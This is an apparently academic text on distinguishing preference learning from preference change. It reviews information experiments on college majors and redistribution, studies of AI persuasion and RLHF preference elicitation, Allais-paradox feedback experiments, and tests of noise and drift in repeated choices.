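Students revised the forecasts of their own earnings in the right direction, but only slightly, raising them by about 0.08% for every 1% by which they had underestimated graduates' earnings. This seems reasonable, since a student knows things about themselves that a national average leaves out. At an intermediate stage, Wiswall and Zafar gave each student one of four sets of figures, chosen at random. Figures specific to gender and field changed forecasts about twice as much as general ones, which suggests that students were responding to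 the content.

Before receiving the information, students who expected to earn 1% more in a field, relative to humanities, gave odds of majoring in it that were about 1.6% higher. Wiswall and Zafar then compared each student's answers before and after the information, which removes the effect of fixed tastes. By this measure, a 1% rise in expected earnings raised the odds by only 0.15%, which is not statistically significant at the usual levels. Leaving out students who revised their earnings forecasts by more than $50,000 raises the estimate to 0.275%, which is significant at the 5% level. Both estimates are far below 1.6%, probably because students expect to earn more in fields they already like. An observer who looked only at expected earnings and choices would greatly overstate how much the students care about money.

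What Wiswall and Zafar call taste includes both enjoyment and the difficulty of switching majors, which grows as students get closer to graduation. The response to earnings was nearly twice as large among first- and second-year students as in the whole sample. A student who responds little to new facts may therefore have learned a lot but no longer be able to act on it easily.

The 0.15% estimate depends on tastes staying fixed during the survey. Wiswall and Zafar write that they "cannot test this assumption directly". They argue that tastes are unlikely to change in the few minutes between the two sets of questions, and they asked about many other beliefs that the figures might have affected. Some of these beliefs changed. After seeing only earnings and employment figures, students on average rated their own ability higher in every field, perhaps because they associated high pay with difficult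 work.

One shift in their results does not seem to come from changed beliefs about pay. After the information, students on average lowered their earnings forecasts for business and engineering, yet raised their odds of majoring in those fields relative to humanities. Students who cared about pay should have moved the other way, unless their forecasts for humanities fell even further. The way Wiswall and Zafar recorded extreme answers may partly explain this. Many students first gave a 0% chance of majoring in a field, which the analysis treats as 0.1%. A student who then says 2% has raised their odds about twentyfold, though they may only have answered more carefully. The regressions include a separate constant for each field, which absorbs average shifts like this one, so they cannot be used to tell whether any of the shift was a change of taste.

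The first survey also had no group that answered all the questions without receiving information. Every student had seen all the figures by the end, and the estimates for majors come from changes in each student's answers. In 2012, Wiswall and Zafar recruited another 115 students who forecast their earnings twice with no new facts in between, but they used this group to measure the noise in those forecasts.

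Wiswall and Zafar also contacted 365 of the original students in early 2012, and 115 replied. Of these, 18 had changed their most likely major during the first survey. Nearly two years later, 14 of the 18 were in the major they had switched to, and 4 were in their original choice. A brief effect of seeing the figures would probably have worn off by then. But the study had no comparison group for the same period, and the students might have found similar information elsewhere. Those who switched had also taken courses in their new field by 2012, so some may have come to like it.

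Wiswall and Zafar estimate that the information was worth as much to the average student as a 6.4% rise in annual earnings, although the median student gained nothing. They assume that each student's tastes did not change. If the information had changed those tastes, they would have had to choose whether to use the old or the new tastes in the calculation.

### When beliefs move and choices barely do

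Kuziemko and colleagues (2015) gave people accurate information about the income distribution. Haaland and colleagues report that this made recipients 12 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had increased, but left their views on policy largely unchanged. Alesina and colleagues (2018) gave people information about social mobility, which raised their estimate of the chance of staying in the poorest fifth by 9.7 percentage points but had essentially no average effect on their policy preferences.

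In the equation, b was close to zero for these beliefs. People may support or oppose redistribution for reasons that don't depend on the trend in inequality, or they may distrust the government to do anything about inequality. An average near zero can also hide people moving in opposite directions. Given these results, if someone's views on taxes shift sharply soon after they read about inequality outside the laboratory, the new belief alone is probably not the reason, unless they are unlike most people in these studies.

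Other beliefs seem to matter more. Haaland and Roth (2020) told people about research that found no harm to the labour market from low-skilled immigration. Participants became 0.17 standard deviations more optimistic about its labour market effects and 0.14 standard deviations more favourable to such immigration. If the research affected preferences only through this belief, a change of one standard deviation in the belief changed the preference by about 0.8 standard deviations. But the research may also have changed people's minds about other effects of immigration.

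*The Effects of Earnings Disclosure on College Enrollment Decisions*, by Hastings, Neilson and Zimmerman, evaluated a Chilean government programme that told college applicants what graduates earned and what degrees cost. Low-income and low-achieving applicants to low-earning degrees had overestimated past graduates' earnings by more than 100%. The information reduced low-income students' demand for low-return degrees by 4.6%. This response may have been modest relative to the error because these students cared about things other than pay, or because many of them did not take in or believe the figures.

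A study has to check what people know after they receive information to tell preference learning from preference change. In a field experiment, LaRiviere, Czajkowski and colleagues (*What is the Causal Effect of Knowledge on Preferences*, 2018) tested what people knew about a good, gave them randomly varied amounts of new information, asked how much they valued the good, and then tested their knowledge again. The results fit a model in which people learn only part of what they read and get tired. They also fit confirmation bias, where people favour evidence that agrees with what they already think, or accurate starting beliefs combined with reluctance to put effort into learning more.

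Giving people information does not always inform them. Someone who makes the same choice after reading ten facts may remember only two, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the facts don't matter to them. If someone's choice changes but they cannot recall the facts, learning those facts is a poor explanation for the change, although people sometimes keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it.

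### AI persuasion with and without facts

Experimenters can also take the facts out of a message and see how much of its effect is left. Language models make this easier because a researcher can tell them what kinds of argument to use in thousands of conversations. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) did this with people who believed conspiracy theories. A model that could use facts and evidence in its arguments reduced those beliefs, while one that couldn't had little or no effect.

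This suggests that the conversations worked by informing people, not just because the model was polite or patient. But the outcome was a belief about the world, which is the kind of thing facts can most obviously correct. The same comparison might come out differently for a taste or a political goal. If a conversation without facts changed what someone wanted, that would point to something other than ordinary learning, but it would not prove it. A model can inform people without citing facts, such as by mentioning a consideration they had overlooked or implying that most people agree with it.

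Williams-Ceci and co-authors kept the arguments similar but varied how people encountered them. Some participants wrote about a social issue with an AI writing assistant whose suggested text leaned towards one side. Others read similar arguments as plain text. The views of those who wrote with the assistant moved further towards the side its suggestions favoured.

If the arguments alone were responsible, both groups' opinions should have shifted by about the same amount, so the extra shift must come from something about writing with the assistant. People may pay closer attention to an argument while using it in a sentence, so they may have learned more from the same material. They may also have adjusted their opinion to match what they had just written. Testing what both groups remembered would help distinguish these explanations, and a later survey would show whether the shift lasted.

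### Changing the question while the preference stays fixed

In all of these studies, the researchers have to infer people's tastes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this by teaching participants a reward function. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains AI systems by having people compare pairs of behaviours and using an algorithm to infer a reward function from their answers.

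Participants learned a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid, then compared pairs of short paths. In a typical version, each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50. Two sensible people with the same reward function can disagree about which path is better. One might judge a path by the total points earned along it (its *partial return*), and the other by how far it falls short of the best possible play (its *regret*).

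Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. Path A takes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. It earns −3 + 2 = −1 and ends eight moves away, where the best remaining total is 42. Its overall total is 41, so its regret is 4. Path B takes three moves towards the destination and picks up no coins. It earns −3 and ends two moves away, where the best remaining total is 48. Its overall total is 45, so its regret is 0. Path A has the higher partial return but also the higher regret.

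Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one of these ways of judging without changing the reward function. They displayed each path's partial return or regret, trained participants to calculate it, or changed the wording of the question. Instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", the reworded questions asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. The table shows whether answers fitted the intended way of judging better than the control group's did.

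| What changed | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards lower regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in one game, choices in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Yes, small effect (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

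Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to favour a measure other than regret, but in a version of the game with random events, the question moved answers significantly towards lower regret.

These participants had the same point values in mind but used them differently to answer, so they had not changed their tastes or learned more about them. A shift in stated preferences that new beliefs cannot explain may therefore be a shift in how people turn their tastes into answers. An assistant that changed its wording between two conversations could mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the user's tastes.

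The experiment is a simplified case. Most of the groups were small, and the points came from a game that people had learned that day, so they may have been easier to set aside than a real taste. Showing the numbers on screen also gave participants some help with the arithmetic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked whether their interventions had simply taught people more about the point values, and concluded that they had not.

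### When a fact does more than inform

Showing students a table of salaries tells them what graduates earn and also makes them think about salaries. In Dietrich and List's model, this could make pay matter to someone who had previously ignored it, which would be a change in preference without any change in belief. Wiswall and Zafar mention this possibility. *Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024) describes research by Conlon (2024) showing that information redirects attention as well as shifting beliefs.

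Asking everyone about their beliefs beforehand helps separate learning from the effect of attention, because the questions make the control group think about the subject too. Researchers can also check whether the effect is larger for people whose beliefs were further from the truth, as we would expect if they were learning. A follow-up survey gives the extra attention time to fade, and with an active control group, everyone reads about the same topic.

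None of these remedies rules out a change in preferences caused by the content itself. If one group reads a gloomy economic forecast and another reads a cheerful one, both think about the economy, but the gloomy forecast may also make its readers more anxious and less willing to take risks. Their spending would then fall by more than their new beliefs can explain. Comparing them with the active control group would not reveal why, but separately measuring their willingness to take risks might.

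Facts can also change beliefs that the experimenter did not ask about, which researchers call *cross-learning*. In one study by Coibion and colleagues, information about inflation also changed people's expectations of economic growth. An analyst who measured only inflation beliefs could mistake the effect of the growth beliefs for a change in preferences, or wrongly attribute it to the inflation beliefs.

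The usual remedy is to measure the other beliefs that the information is likely to change. Experimenters can also give both groups the same facts on those subjects, although this may distract people from the main message. Chopra and colleagues (2024) found that people who had received information about the housing market later also revised their expectations of inflation. In a further experiment, they gave people a reason for the housing forecast, based on either supply or demand, to limit what else people would infer from it.

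### Participants who try to please

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called an *experimenter demand effect*. Someone who has just read that tea improves sleep may think they are supposed to prefer tea now, and say that they do. The result looks like learning if they also say they believe the claim, and like a change of taste if they don't.

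De Quidt and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring this by telling some participants what the researchers expect them to do. If their answers barely change, participants are probably not responding much to weaker hints either. Haaland and colleagues report that such effects have been fairly small in online surveys but warn that they may be larger on sensitive subjects.

Haaland and Roth used a disguised follow-up. Some time after the experiment, a survey company invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated study, which began with a new consent form and several questions on other subjects. If people don't connect the two surveys, they have no reason to give the answers they think the first researchers wanted. An assistant could do something similar by checking a preference during an ordinary later task instead of right after explaining something to the user.

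Measuring real decisions also helps, because few people would sell a house, or hold off selling, to please a researcher. Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2020) studied actual home sales and found that when people expected home prices to rise by one percentage point more, the chance that they would sell within six months fell by 2.5 percentage points. Such records show that the information affected real decisions, but not whether it did so by changing beliefs or tastes.

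### Noise in reported beliefs

People often give a slightly different answer when asked the same thing twice, and this can make learning look like a change in taste. For the tea drinkers, each expected minute of sleep adds 0.05 to the log odds. If only half of the variation in their reported changes of belief is real, an ordinary regression will estimate b as about 0.025. For a person whose belief truly rose by 20 minutes, that estimate implies a rise of 0.5 in the log odds. The actual rise is 1, so half of the person's response appears unrelated to belief.

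Wiswall and Zafar used their 2012 control group to check for this. Those students had no new information, so any change in their earnings forecasts was noise. The noise was small enough, compared with the changes among students who saw the figures, to bias the estimates by only 1.6%. Noise in reported choices is less of a problem, since it makes b less certain without pulling it towards zero.

Researchers can also ask about the same belief in several ways, such as in words, as a number, and as probabilities, and use one answer to correct for errors in another. This works only if the errors are unrelated. Someone who exaggerates unemployment out of dislike for the government will probably do so in every format. Paying people for accurate answers reduces such partisan gaps, but it seems to make little difference on less political subjects and may tempt people to look up the answer. People who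 have just read a number may also give a similar one without believing it, so experimenters ask the later question on a different scale or include irrelevant numbers to measure their effect on answers.

Another remedy uses the random assignment. The analyst divides the average effect of the information on choice by its average effect on belief, so that individual errors largely cancel out. This estimate is valid only if the information affects choices solely through the measured belief, a condition that economists call the exclusion restriction. If the article raises the tea drinkers' average belief by 20 minutes and their log odds by 1.4, the analyst gets b = 0.07. The true value in the earlier example was 0.05, so the estimate is 0.02 too high because it counts a growing fondness for tea as an effect of the belief.

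## Repeating the same choice with and without anything new to learn

People who receive a new fact also think about the question again, and thinking can change a choice by itself. Experimenters can measure this by repeating a question and telling people nothing in between. In a fuller version, everyone repeats the choice, but only some people see how each choice turned out. Both groups get the same practice, so a difference between them comes from seeing the outcomes or from knowing they will appear.

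Most of these experiments use gambles with stated odds. If a person knows that a gamble has an 80% chance of paying €40, they learn nothing more about the odds by winning or losing it once. They may learn how it feels to lose, or how often an 80% chance fails. Under standard theory they should need neither lesson, and feedback should not change their choices.

### The Allais paradox

Suppose someone chooses between €30 for certain and an 80% chance of €40, and then between a 25% chance of €30 and a 20% chance of €40. Many people take the certain €30 in the first choice and the 20% chance of €40 in the second. The amounts are invented, but the pattern is a version of the Allais paradox, which Maurice Allais discovered in 1952 and published in 1953. As Mongin (2019) explains, the paradox challenges the expected-utility rule, under which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability.

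The second question is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Write u for the value of a sum of money and let u(€0) be 0. Someone who prefers the certain €30 has

u(€30) > 0.8 × u(€40).

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u(€30) > 0.2 × u(€40),

so they should also take the 25% chance of €30. No values of u allow the common pattern. Either these people have a taste for certainty that the rule leaves out, or they misjudge probabilities and would choose differently with more experience. The second possibility is a kind of preference learning.

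*Learning in the Allais Paradox* (van de Kuilen and Wakker, 2006) found that choices converged to expected utility when people could learn by both thought and experience, and less so when they could only think. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) describes the design. The 52 students were in two groups of 26. After two trial rounds, they went through 15 more, each with a pair of questions like the two above but with different gambles. Students in one group played out their chosen gamble after each decision, and those in the other did not.

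The page *Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)* lists every choice. The table gives the number of people in the first and last of the 15 rounds.

| Pair of choices | Feedback, round 1 | Feedback, round 15 | No feedback, round 1 | No feedback, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the expected-utility rule | 12 | 6 | 18 | 16 |
| Safer option both times | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Riskier option both times | 7 | 13 | 5 | 6 |

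Violations halved with feedback and barely fell without it. But the groups already differed in round 1, either by chance or because the trial rounds had begun to affect the feedback group. The sample was also small, with 26 people per group.

The feedback group also moved in only one direction. The number of people who chose the riskier option on both questions rose from 7 to 13, while the number who chose the safer option on both stayed at 7. They may have learned to treat the two questions alike, or they may just have become more willing to gamble. Someone with the usual Allais pattern already gambles on the second question, so they only have to start gambling on the first to satisfy the rule.

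In the group without feedback, seven people made the same rule-breaking pair of choices in each of the last five rounds, and two of them did so in all 15. Nobody in the feedback group did this. Choices this steady are unlikely to be noise. These people may value certainty for its own sake, in which case giving up the pattern would not be an improvement. Van de Kuilen and Wakker make their conclusion conditional on the view that genuine preferences are the ones people show after proper learning and with proper incentives.

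A follow-up experiment with 62 participants measured how people weight probabilities. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, so a graph of the weights against the stated probabilities is curved. The curve moved significantly towards a straight line only when participants got feedback after each choice. A general rise in risk-taking would not explain this well, because someone whose curve straightens should gamble more on likely wins but less on unlikely ones.

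### Effects that appear before any outcome

Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, ran seven experiments with 540 people and concluded that feedback works mainly by changing how people feel about risk in advance. In the basic version, participants chose between a certain number of points and a gamble that paid 40 or 60 points with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. The gamble had the higher average payoff in half of the problems and the certain amount in the other half, so people could take more risks without choosing better. Each person made 240 choices, facing every problem ten times in a row with feedback and ten times in a row without it, with the blocks in random order.

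Across the six online experiments, feedback raised the log odds of gambling by 0.58, enough to take someone from a 50% chance of gambling to about 64%. It made people gamble more even when the gamble was the worse option. The share of choices that went to the option with the higher average payoff did not rise, and in the three online experiments that showed people the outcomes of both options, it fell by about 2 percentage points.

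If people were learning from outcomes, the increase should start after the first outcome and grow. Nasioulas and colleagues therefore varied whether they told participants at the start of each block that feedback was coming.

| Experiment | People | Outcomes shown | Feedback announced | Increase first appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Chosen option | No | Second choice |
| 2 | 95 | Chosen option | Yes | First choice |
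| 3 | 86 | Both options | No | Third choice |
| 4 | 85 | Both options | Yes | First choice |
| 5 | 80 | Chosen option | Yes | First choice |
| 6 | 84 | Both options | Yes | Second choice |

Experiments 5 and 6 replaced the certain amount with a fairly safe gamble. Risk-taking did not clearly increase on the first choice in experiment 6, but it did in the four experiments with announcements taken together. In the two without announcements, participants found out about the feedback only when the first outcome appeared. Their risk-taking then rose abruptly on the second choice, by about the same amount whether the first outcome had been good or bad.

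Nasioulas and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might gamble more when they expect feedback. If only the chosen option's outcome will appear, curious people have a reason to gamble, because that is the only way to find out what the gamble would pay. If both outcomes will appear, people who play safe may regret it when they see the gamble win, which happens more often when the gamble is likelier to pay. When both outcomes appeared, the effect of feedback grew with the gamble's chance of winning, as the regret explanation predicts. When only one appeared, the effect was about the same at every probability.

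Nasioulas and colleagues also looked for learning from one choice to the next. A person who learns from outcomes should be more likely to gamble again after a win. Participants were less likely to do so, especially when wins were rare, which fits the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a win makes another win less likely. The researchers conclude that learning played no part. That may be too strong, since the fallacy could have hidden a smaller effect of learning. Each person also completed 12 blocks with feedback, and had already seen outcomes for other gambles before every block except the first. Some may have learned in the early blocks that they enjoy watching a gamble play out, which would raise their risk-taking from the first choice of later blocks.

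A model called BEAST, which won a competition for predicting choices like these, assumes that people draw on past outcomes once they have feedback. When Nasioulas and colleagues fitted it to their data, it reproduced the overall rise in risk-taking. But it did not produce the rise on the first choice, and it predicted that people would gamble again after a win. An analyst who had only the overall rates, without the timing of choices, could easily have taken the model's fit as evidence of learning.

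Whether an effect of anticipating feedback is a change of preference again depends on how the option is described. If the option is "a 50% chance of 60 points", people's preferences changed, because they ranked the same option differently when they expected feedback. If the option is "a 50% chance of 60 points, and I will find out whether I won", their preferences, including one for finding out, may have stayed the same while the experimenter changed the offer. The effect doesn't involve learning under either description.

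This complicates the result on the Allais paradox. Knowing they would see the outcome may have led some of the people who played out their gambles to switch from the usual Allais pattern to the riskier option both times. The first round does not support this explanation, since the feedback group chose the safer option 26 times out of 52 and the other group 24 times. By the last round, the feedback group chose it 20 times and the other group still 24. Feedback therefore seems to have had a gradual effect, but the difference is only a few choices.

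### Learning by thinking

The rough rule that a shift without new information suggests drift fails if people can learn just by thinking. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested this possibility with 308 people in the UK and Germany. Participants chose from 15 menus, each shown five times and containing two to four gambles from a set of seven. They saw no outcomes during the 75 decisions. They could decline to choose, but if the computer later drew that menu for payment, they had to choose then and pay a fee of 50 pence or cents.

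Choices are consistent if one ranking of the seven gambles explains all of them. The share of participants who were consistent without ever declining rose from 34% in the first round of 15 menus to 57.5% in the fifth. The share who also satisfied expected utility rose from 24% to 40%. The share who violated transitivity, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 25% to 12%. The average decision took 20.7 seconds in the first round and 8.1 in the last.

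Both rounds used the same menus in the same order, so people improved without any new facts about the gambles. An observer applying the rough rule would have classified their changed choices as drift.

The consistency of people's choices in each round may help distinguish learning from change. Someone working out what they like goes from choices that fit no ranking to choices that fit one, while someone whose tastes have drifted goes from one coherent ranking to another. Both patterns appear in the data. Some people became consistent, and of the 81 who chose consistently in both the first and second rounds, only 42 had the same ranking both times. Between the fourth and fifth rounds, 99 of 141 kept the same ranking. It is unlikely that so many people's tastes in gambling changed within one session. More likely, they found some of the gambles about equally good.

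These results seem to conflict with those of van de Kuilen and Wakker, whose participants hardly improved by thinking alone. Much of the conflict disappears when we look at which rule people broke. The Allais paradox violates the *independence* condition of expected utility, which says that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which one a person prefers. Dohmen and Gerasimou found one of their smallest improvements on this condition. The share of people who violated it fell from 32% to 25%, a drop not quite significant at the 5% level. Thinking seems to help people keep their choices consistent more than it helps them apply independence.

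Other experiments have had mixed results. Dohmen and Gerasimou describe one by Hey (2001) in which 53 people answered the same 100 questions in five sessions, at least two days apart, and showed no sign of becoming more consistent. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2015) showed 54 students the same 20 menus four times and found that violations, including those of independence, fell significantly.

Becoming more consistent does not prove that people discovered tastes they already had. A participant might adopt a rule such as "take the safest gamble" in the second round and keep to it, which would also make their choices faster and more consistent. Almost everyone who satisfied expected utility throughout the experiment did prefer safer gambles. Economists and psychologists call the two possibilities "discovered" and "constructed" preferences, and Dohmen and Gerasimou leave open which applies. Showing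 the early menus in a different order to different groups might help to separate them, because a rule made up during the experiment may depend on which menus people saw first, while an existing taste should not.

Thinking also did not lead everyone to a decision. About 15% of participants declined at least one choice in every round, and 20 people declined the same difficult menu all five times. Those 20 may have had no ranking of the two gambles to discover, or may have thought the sums too small to be worth the effort.

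### How often answers change when nothing has happened

The noise floor is easy to work out for someone with fixed tastes and nothing left to learn. If they choose tea with probability p each time, and the two answers are independent, the chance that the answers differ is

2 × p × (1 − p).

At the start of the coffee and tea example, the person chose tea 12% of the time, so two of their answers would differ 21% of the time. For someone who chooses tea half the time, the figure is 50%.

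Suppose an assistant asks a user ten unrelated questions twice, and each answer has a 21% chance of changing through noise alone. On average, about two answers would change. Five or more would change by chance only about 4% of the time.

Dohmen and Gerasimou measured how often people chose one gamble from a pair in the first round and the other in the fifth.

| Pair of gambles | Pairs | People who switched, out of 308 |
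|---|---|---|
| One is plainly better | 2 | 1% and 5% |
| Equal average payoff, one clearly safer | 3 | 22% to 24% |
| Equal average payoff, one safer by most measures | 2 | 12% and 14% |
| Equal average payoff, neither clearly safer | 2 | 28% and 30% |

A single noise floor for all questions would therefore be misleading. If 20% of people change their answer after reading an article, that is a strong effect if one option is plainly better, but no effect if the options are close. The floor has to come from the same question or a very similar one. These rates are for gambles over small sums within one session, and the rates may be quite different for questions about moral dilemmas or careers.

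The rates also overstate the noise, because some of the people who switched had learned by thinking. At the end of the experiment, Dohmen and Gerasimou showed these people the pair again and asked which gamble they now preferred, without saying which they had chosen first. About 71% of the answers named the later choice, 25.5% named the earlier one, and the rest were "I don't know".

This gives a rough way to divide the switches between chance and reflection. If people who switched by chance are equally likely to name either gamble, and people who switched after reflection always name the later one, then the 25.5% who named the earlier choice are matched by another 25.5% who named the later one by chance. Chance then accounts for about half of all switches, and reflection for most of the other half. The share due to reflection is smaller if some people named the later choice only because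 they remembered it better, which they may have.

A switch may also mean that the person likes both options equally. When Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed for ties, 26% of participants fitted a single ranking across all 75 decisions, and more than half of these people had at least one tie. Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that treating every inconsistency as a tie would make ties appear everywhere. Dohmen and Gerasimou avoid this by requiring the ties to fit the rest of the person's choices. Someone who alternates between A and B on one menu, but always takes A when C and D are also available, doesn't meet this requirement.

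The direction of the switches also matters. Suppose 100 people choose between tea and coffee twice. If 9 switch from tea to coffee and 9 from coffee to tea, the total of 18 is what noise would produce. If 3 switch to coffee and 15 to tea, the total is the same, but a difference that large would rarely occur by chance. Even equal numbers in both directions do not rule out changes of taste, because opposite changes can cancel out, as in the averaging test.

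Repeating the question after different delays would help separate noise from drift. Noise should be about the same after a day as after a month, but preferences have had more time to drift after a month. If 18% of people change their answer after a day and 30% after a month, noise alone doesn't explain the extra 12 points, which may come from drift or from things people learned during the month. Very short delays can underestimate noise, since people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

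### Taking the setting away

Someone who learns that tea helps them sleep still knows it after leaving the tea shop. If they prefer tea only while they are in the shop, learning is a poor explanation, unless they forget very quickly. An experimenter can check for this with a *return test*, which measures choices before, during and after a change in the person's surroundings. A shift that disappears when the person returns to the old setting probably came from the new setting, perhaps because it drew attention to some considerations and away from others. A shift that lasts could be either learning or a lasting change of taste, and the test cannot distinguish them.

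Forgetting can complicate the test, since new beliefs can fade within weeks, as they did after the recession forecast. Testing what people remember would help. If they still hold the new belief but their choices have gone back, forgetting is not the reason. Shorter gaps also leave less time to forget.

The gambling experiments by Nasioulas and colleagues include a version of this test, because each person moved back and forth between blocks with and without feedback. Any lasting lesson from the feedback should have carried over into the blocks without it and narrowed the difference between the two, so the remaining difference reflects the part of the effect that comes and goes with feedback. In the experiment on the Allais paradox, the group that received feedback kept it throughout, so this experiment cannot establish whether their new choices would have lasted.

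Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, applied a similar test to conversations with AI. They asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. In each of three phases, participants wrote advice on a different dilemma and then filled in part of a questionnaire about their own values. In the second phase, 150 of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models, without naming any values, to help the person reason but not to recommend anything. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the first or third phase.

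The questionnaire describes people with various goals, and participants rate how similar they are to each person from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted the average rating for social values, such as concern for others and respect for tradition, from the average for personal values, such as achievement and independence. After the conversations, this score had risen 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than in the group that read the text, depending on the model. Most of the shift came from people rating achievement and similar goals higher. One task later, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

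If the conversations had taught people something about their own values, they would have had to forget it during the third phase, which took only about six minutes. They may have learned new considerations about the second dilemma, but these should not affect how they rate their own goals. A lasting change of taste does not fit the results either. Rahman and colleagues think that the conversations briefly made some values more prominent to people. In Dietrich and List's model, this would mean that certain considerations became salient temporarily.

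The other results also count against the idea that people's values moved because they learned from the content. People's written advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, so they had taken something in. But how much they took in did not explain how far their values moved.

The people who had talked to a model returned less fully to their original answers than the comparison with the reading group suggests. Between the second and third phases, their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while those of the reading group rose by 0.11, so about a third of the narrowing in the gap came from the reading group moving up. Across all four groups of values in the questionnaire, the average answers of those who had talked to a model were still 0.22 to 0.24 points from where they began in the third phase,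 down from 0.36 to 0.41 straight after the conversation. The reading group had moved 0.17 points by the third phase. Some of the remaining movement probably comes from writing about three dilemmas in a row or from noise in the answers, and an analyst with no comparison group would have attributed it to the AI.

Rahman and colleagues divided the questionnaire into three parts so that nobody would see the same item twice, and they tested the parts on 100 other people. Scores from the different parts agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.79. But for some groups of values, the average score differed by up to 0.37 points between parts, which is about as large as the effect of the conversations. They therefore varied the order of the parts and adjusted for it in the analysis. Without these precautions, comparing one part before a conversation with another part after it could show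 a shift where there was none.

The second phase also lasted longer for people who talked to a model (12 to 14 minutes) than for people who read (9 minutes), so the shift may have come from spending more time thinking about the dilemma.

In the third phase, people who had talked to a model varied less than the reading group in how strongly they favoured some values over others. The drop was equal to 39% of the original variation, but they had not come to agree on which values mattered most. Rahman and colleagues did not find this narrowing straight after the conversation, and its cause is unclear. A test that checked only whether the average score had returned to its old level would have missed it.

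Other shifts last. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and co-authors in which people chatted for five minutes with a bot that the experimenters had instructed to shift their moral judgments. These chats still had an effect two weeks later. Neutral chats had none. Participants may have learned from the bot's arguments or come to care about different things.

An assistant that infers what a user wants by asking about their priorities right after a long conversation may record an effect of the conversation that will be gone within minutes. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the exchange or again after a delay. The assistant could act on the answer that stays the same both times, at least for decisions that are hard to undo. However, their study covers one conversation of at most ten minutes, and many small shifts might add up over a longer period.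 This is one reason to assign people to talk to an AI for a month.

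## Experiments that assign an untried option

Someone who orders coffee every morning may have guessed wrongly that they dislike tea, may have guessed correctly, or may dislike it now but come to like it after drinking it for a few weeks. All three people order coffee, so an observer can't tell these cases apart by watching, but an experimenter who gives them tea can find out more.

Suppose a person values tea at 0.3 and coffee at 0.5. The experimenter serves them tea every morning for four weeks, then no tea for four weeks. The table uses invented numbers to show how the value they put on tea might change.

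| Type of person | Before | After 1 week of tea | After 4 weeks of tea | After 4 weeks without tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Acquired taste that fades | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Acquired taste that lasts | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Tea was always worth 0.6 to both learners. The quick learner finds this out from the first cup. The slow learner finds some cups better than others, and averages them with a first guess that counts for as much as seven cups. To the people with an acquired taste, tea really was worth only 0.3 at the start. After n weeks of drinking it, it is worth 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.75^n to them, so their liking depends on how much tea they have drunk. One of them loses a quarter of the gain with each week without tea.

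The quick learner is easy to recognise because the value they place on the tea jumps once and then settles. The fading taste becomes apparent when the person stops getting the tea. But the slow learner and the person with a lasting acquired taste both change their valuations gradually and stay where they end up, so their choices alone are poor evidence of which is which.

As in the information experiments, the experimenter should assign the tea at random, because people who choose to try it are probably already curious.

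### What people never find out

*Preference Discovery* reports a 2018 online experiment in which the researchers assigned the participants' preferences. The 646 participants bought bread and ten fictional fruits with a budget of 3 or 6 units per round. Each unit earned points, which the researchers converted to money. Bread was always on sale and always earned 65 points. Each fruit appeared in a quarter or half of the rounds and had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, which differed from person to person.

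Participants first saw a guess at each fruit's value, which was off by a random amount of up to 25 points for some people and up to 49 for others. Buying one unit of a fruit replaced the guess with its true value. Since the true values never changed, every change in a participant's choices came from learning, error or the range of goods on sale.

Most people did not learn all of their tastes. Some played 10 rounds and others 20. After 20 rounds, people had seen an average of 98.5% of the goods on sale but had tried only about 87% of them. Half had tried every good, compared with 16% of those who played 10 rounds. Even after 20 rounds, only 58% had tried every fruit that was better than bread.

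Trying a fruit means giving up something the person already knows they like. A fruit with a starting guess of 40 looks 25 points worse than bread. If it is really worth 75, or 10 points more than bread, a person who has 6 units to spend each round and will see the fruit in five of the ten remaining rounds loses 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 points by never trying it, unless they have found something better. Participants were more likely to try a fruit if its guess was high, it appeared often or the alternatives were poor. As the rounds went on, the untried fruits were increasingly the unpromising ones, and there was less time left to benefit from a good discovery. Because they had more time to benefit, people with 20 rounds should have sampled more at the start than people with 10, but they sampled less in the first round, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

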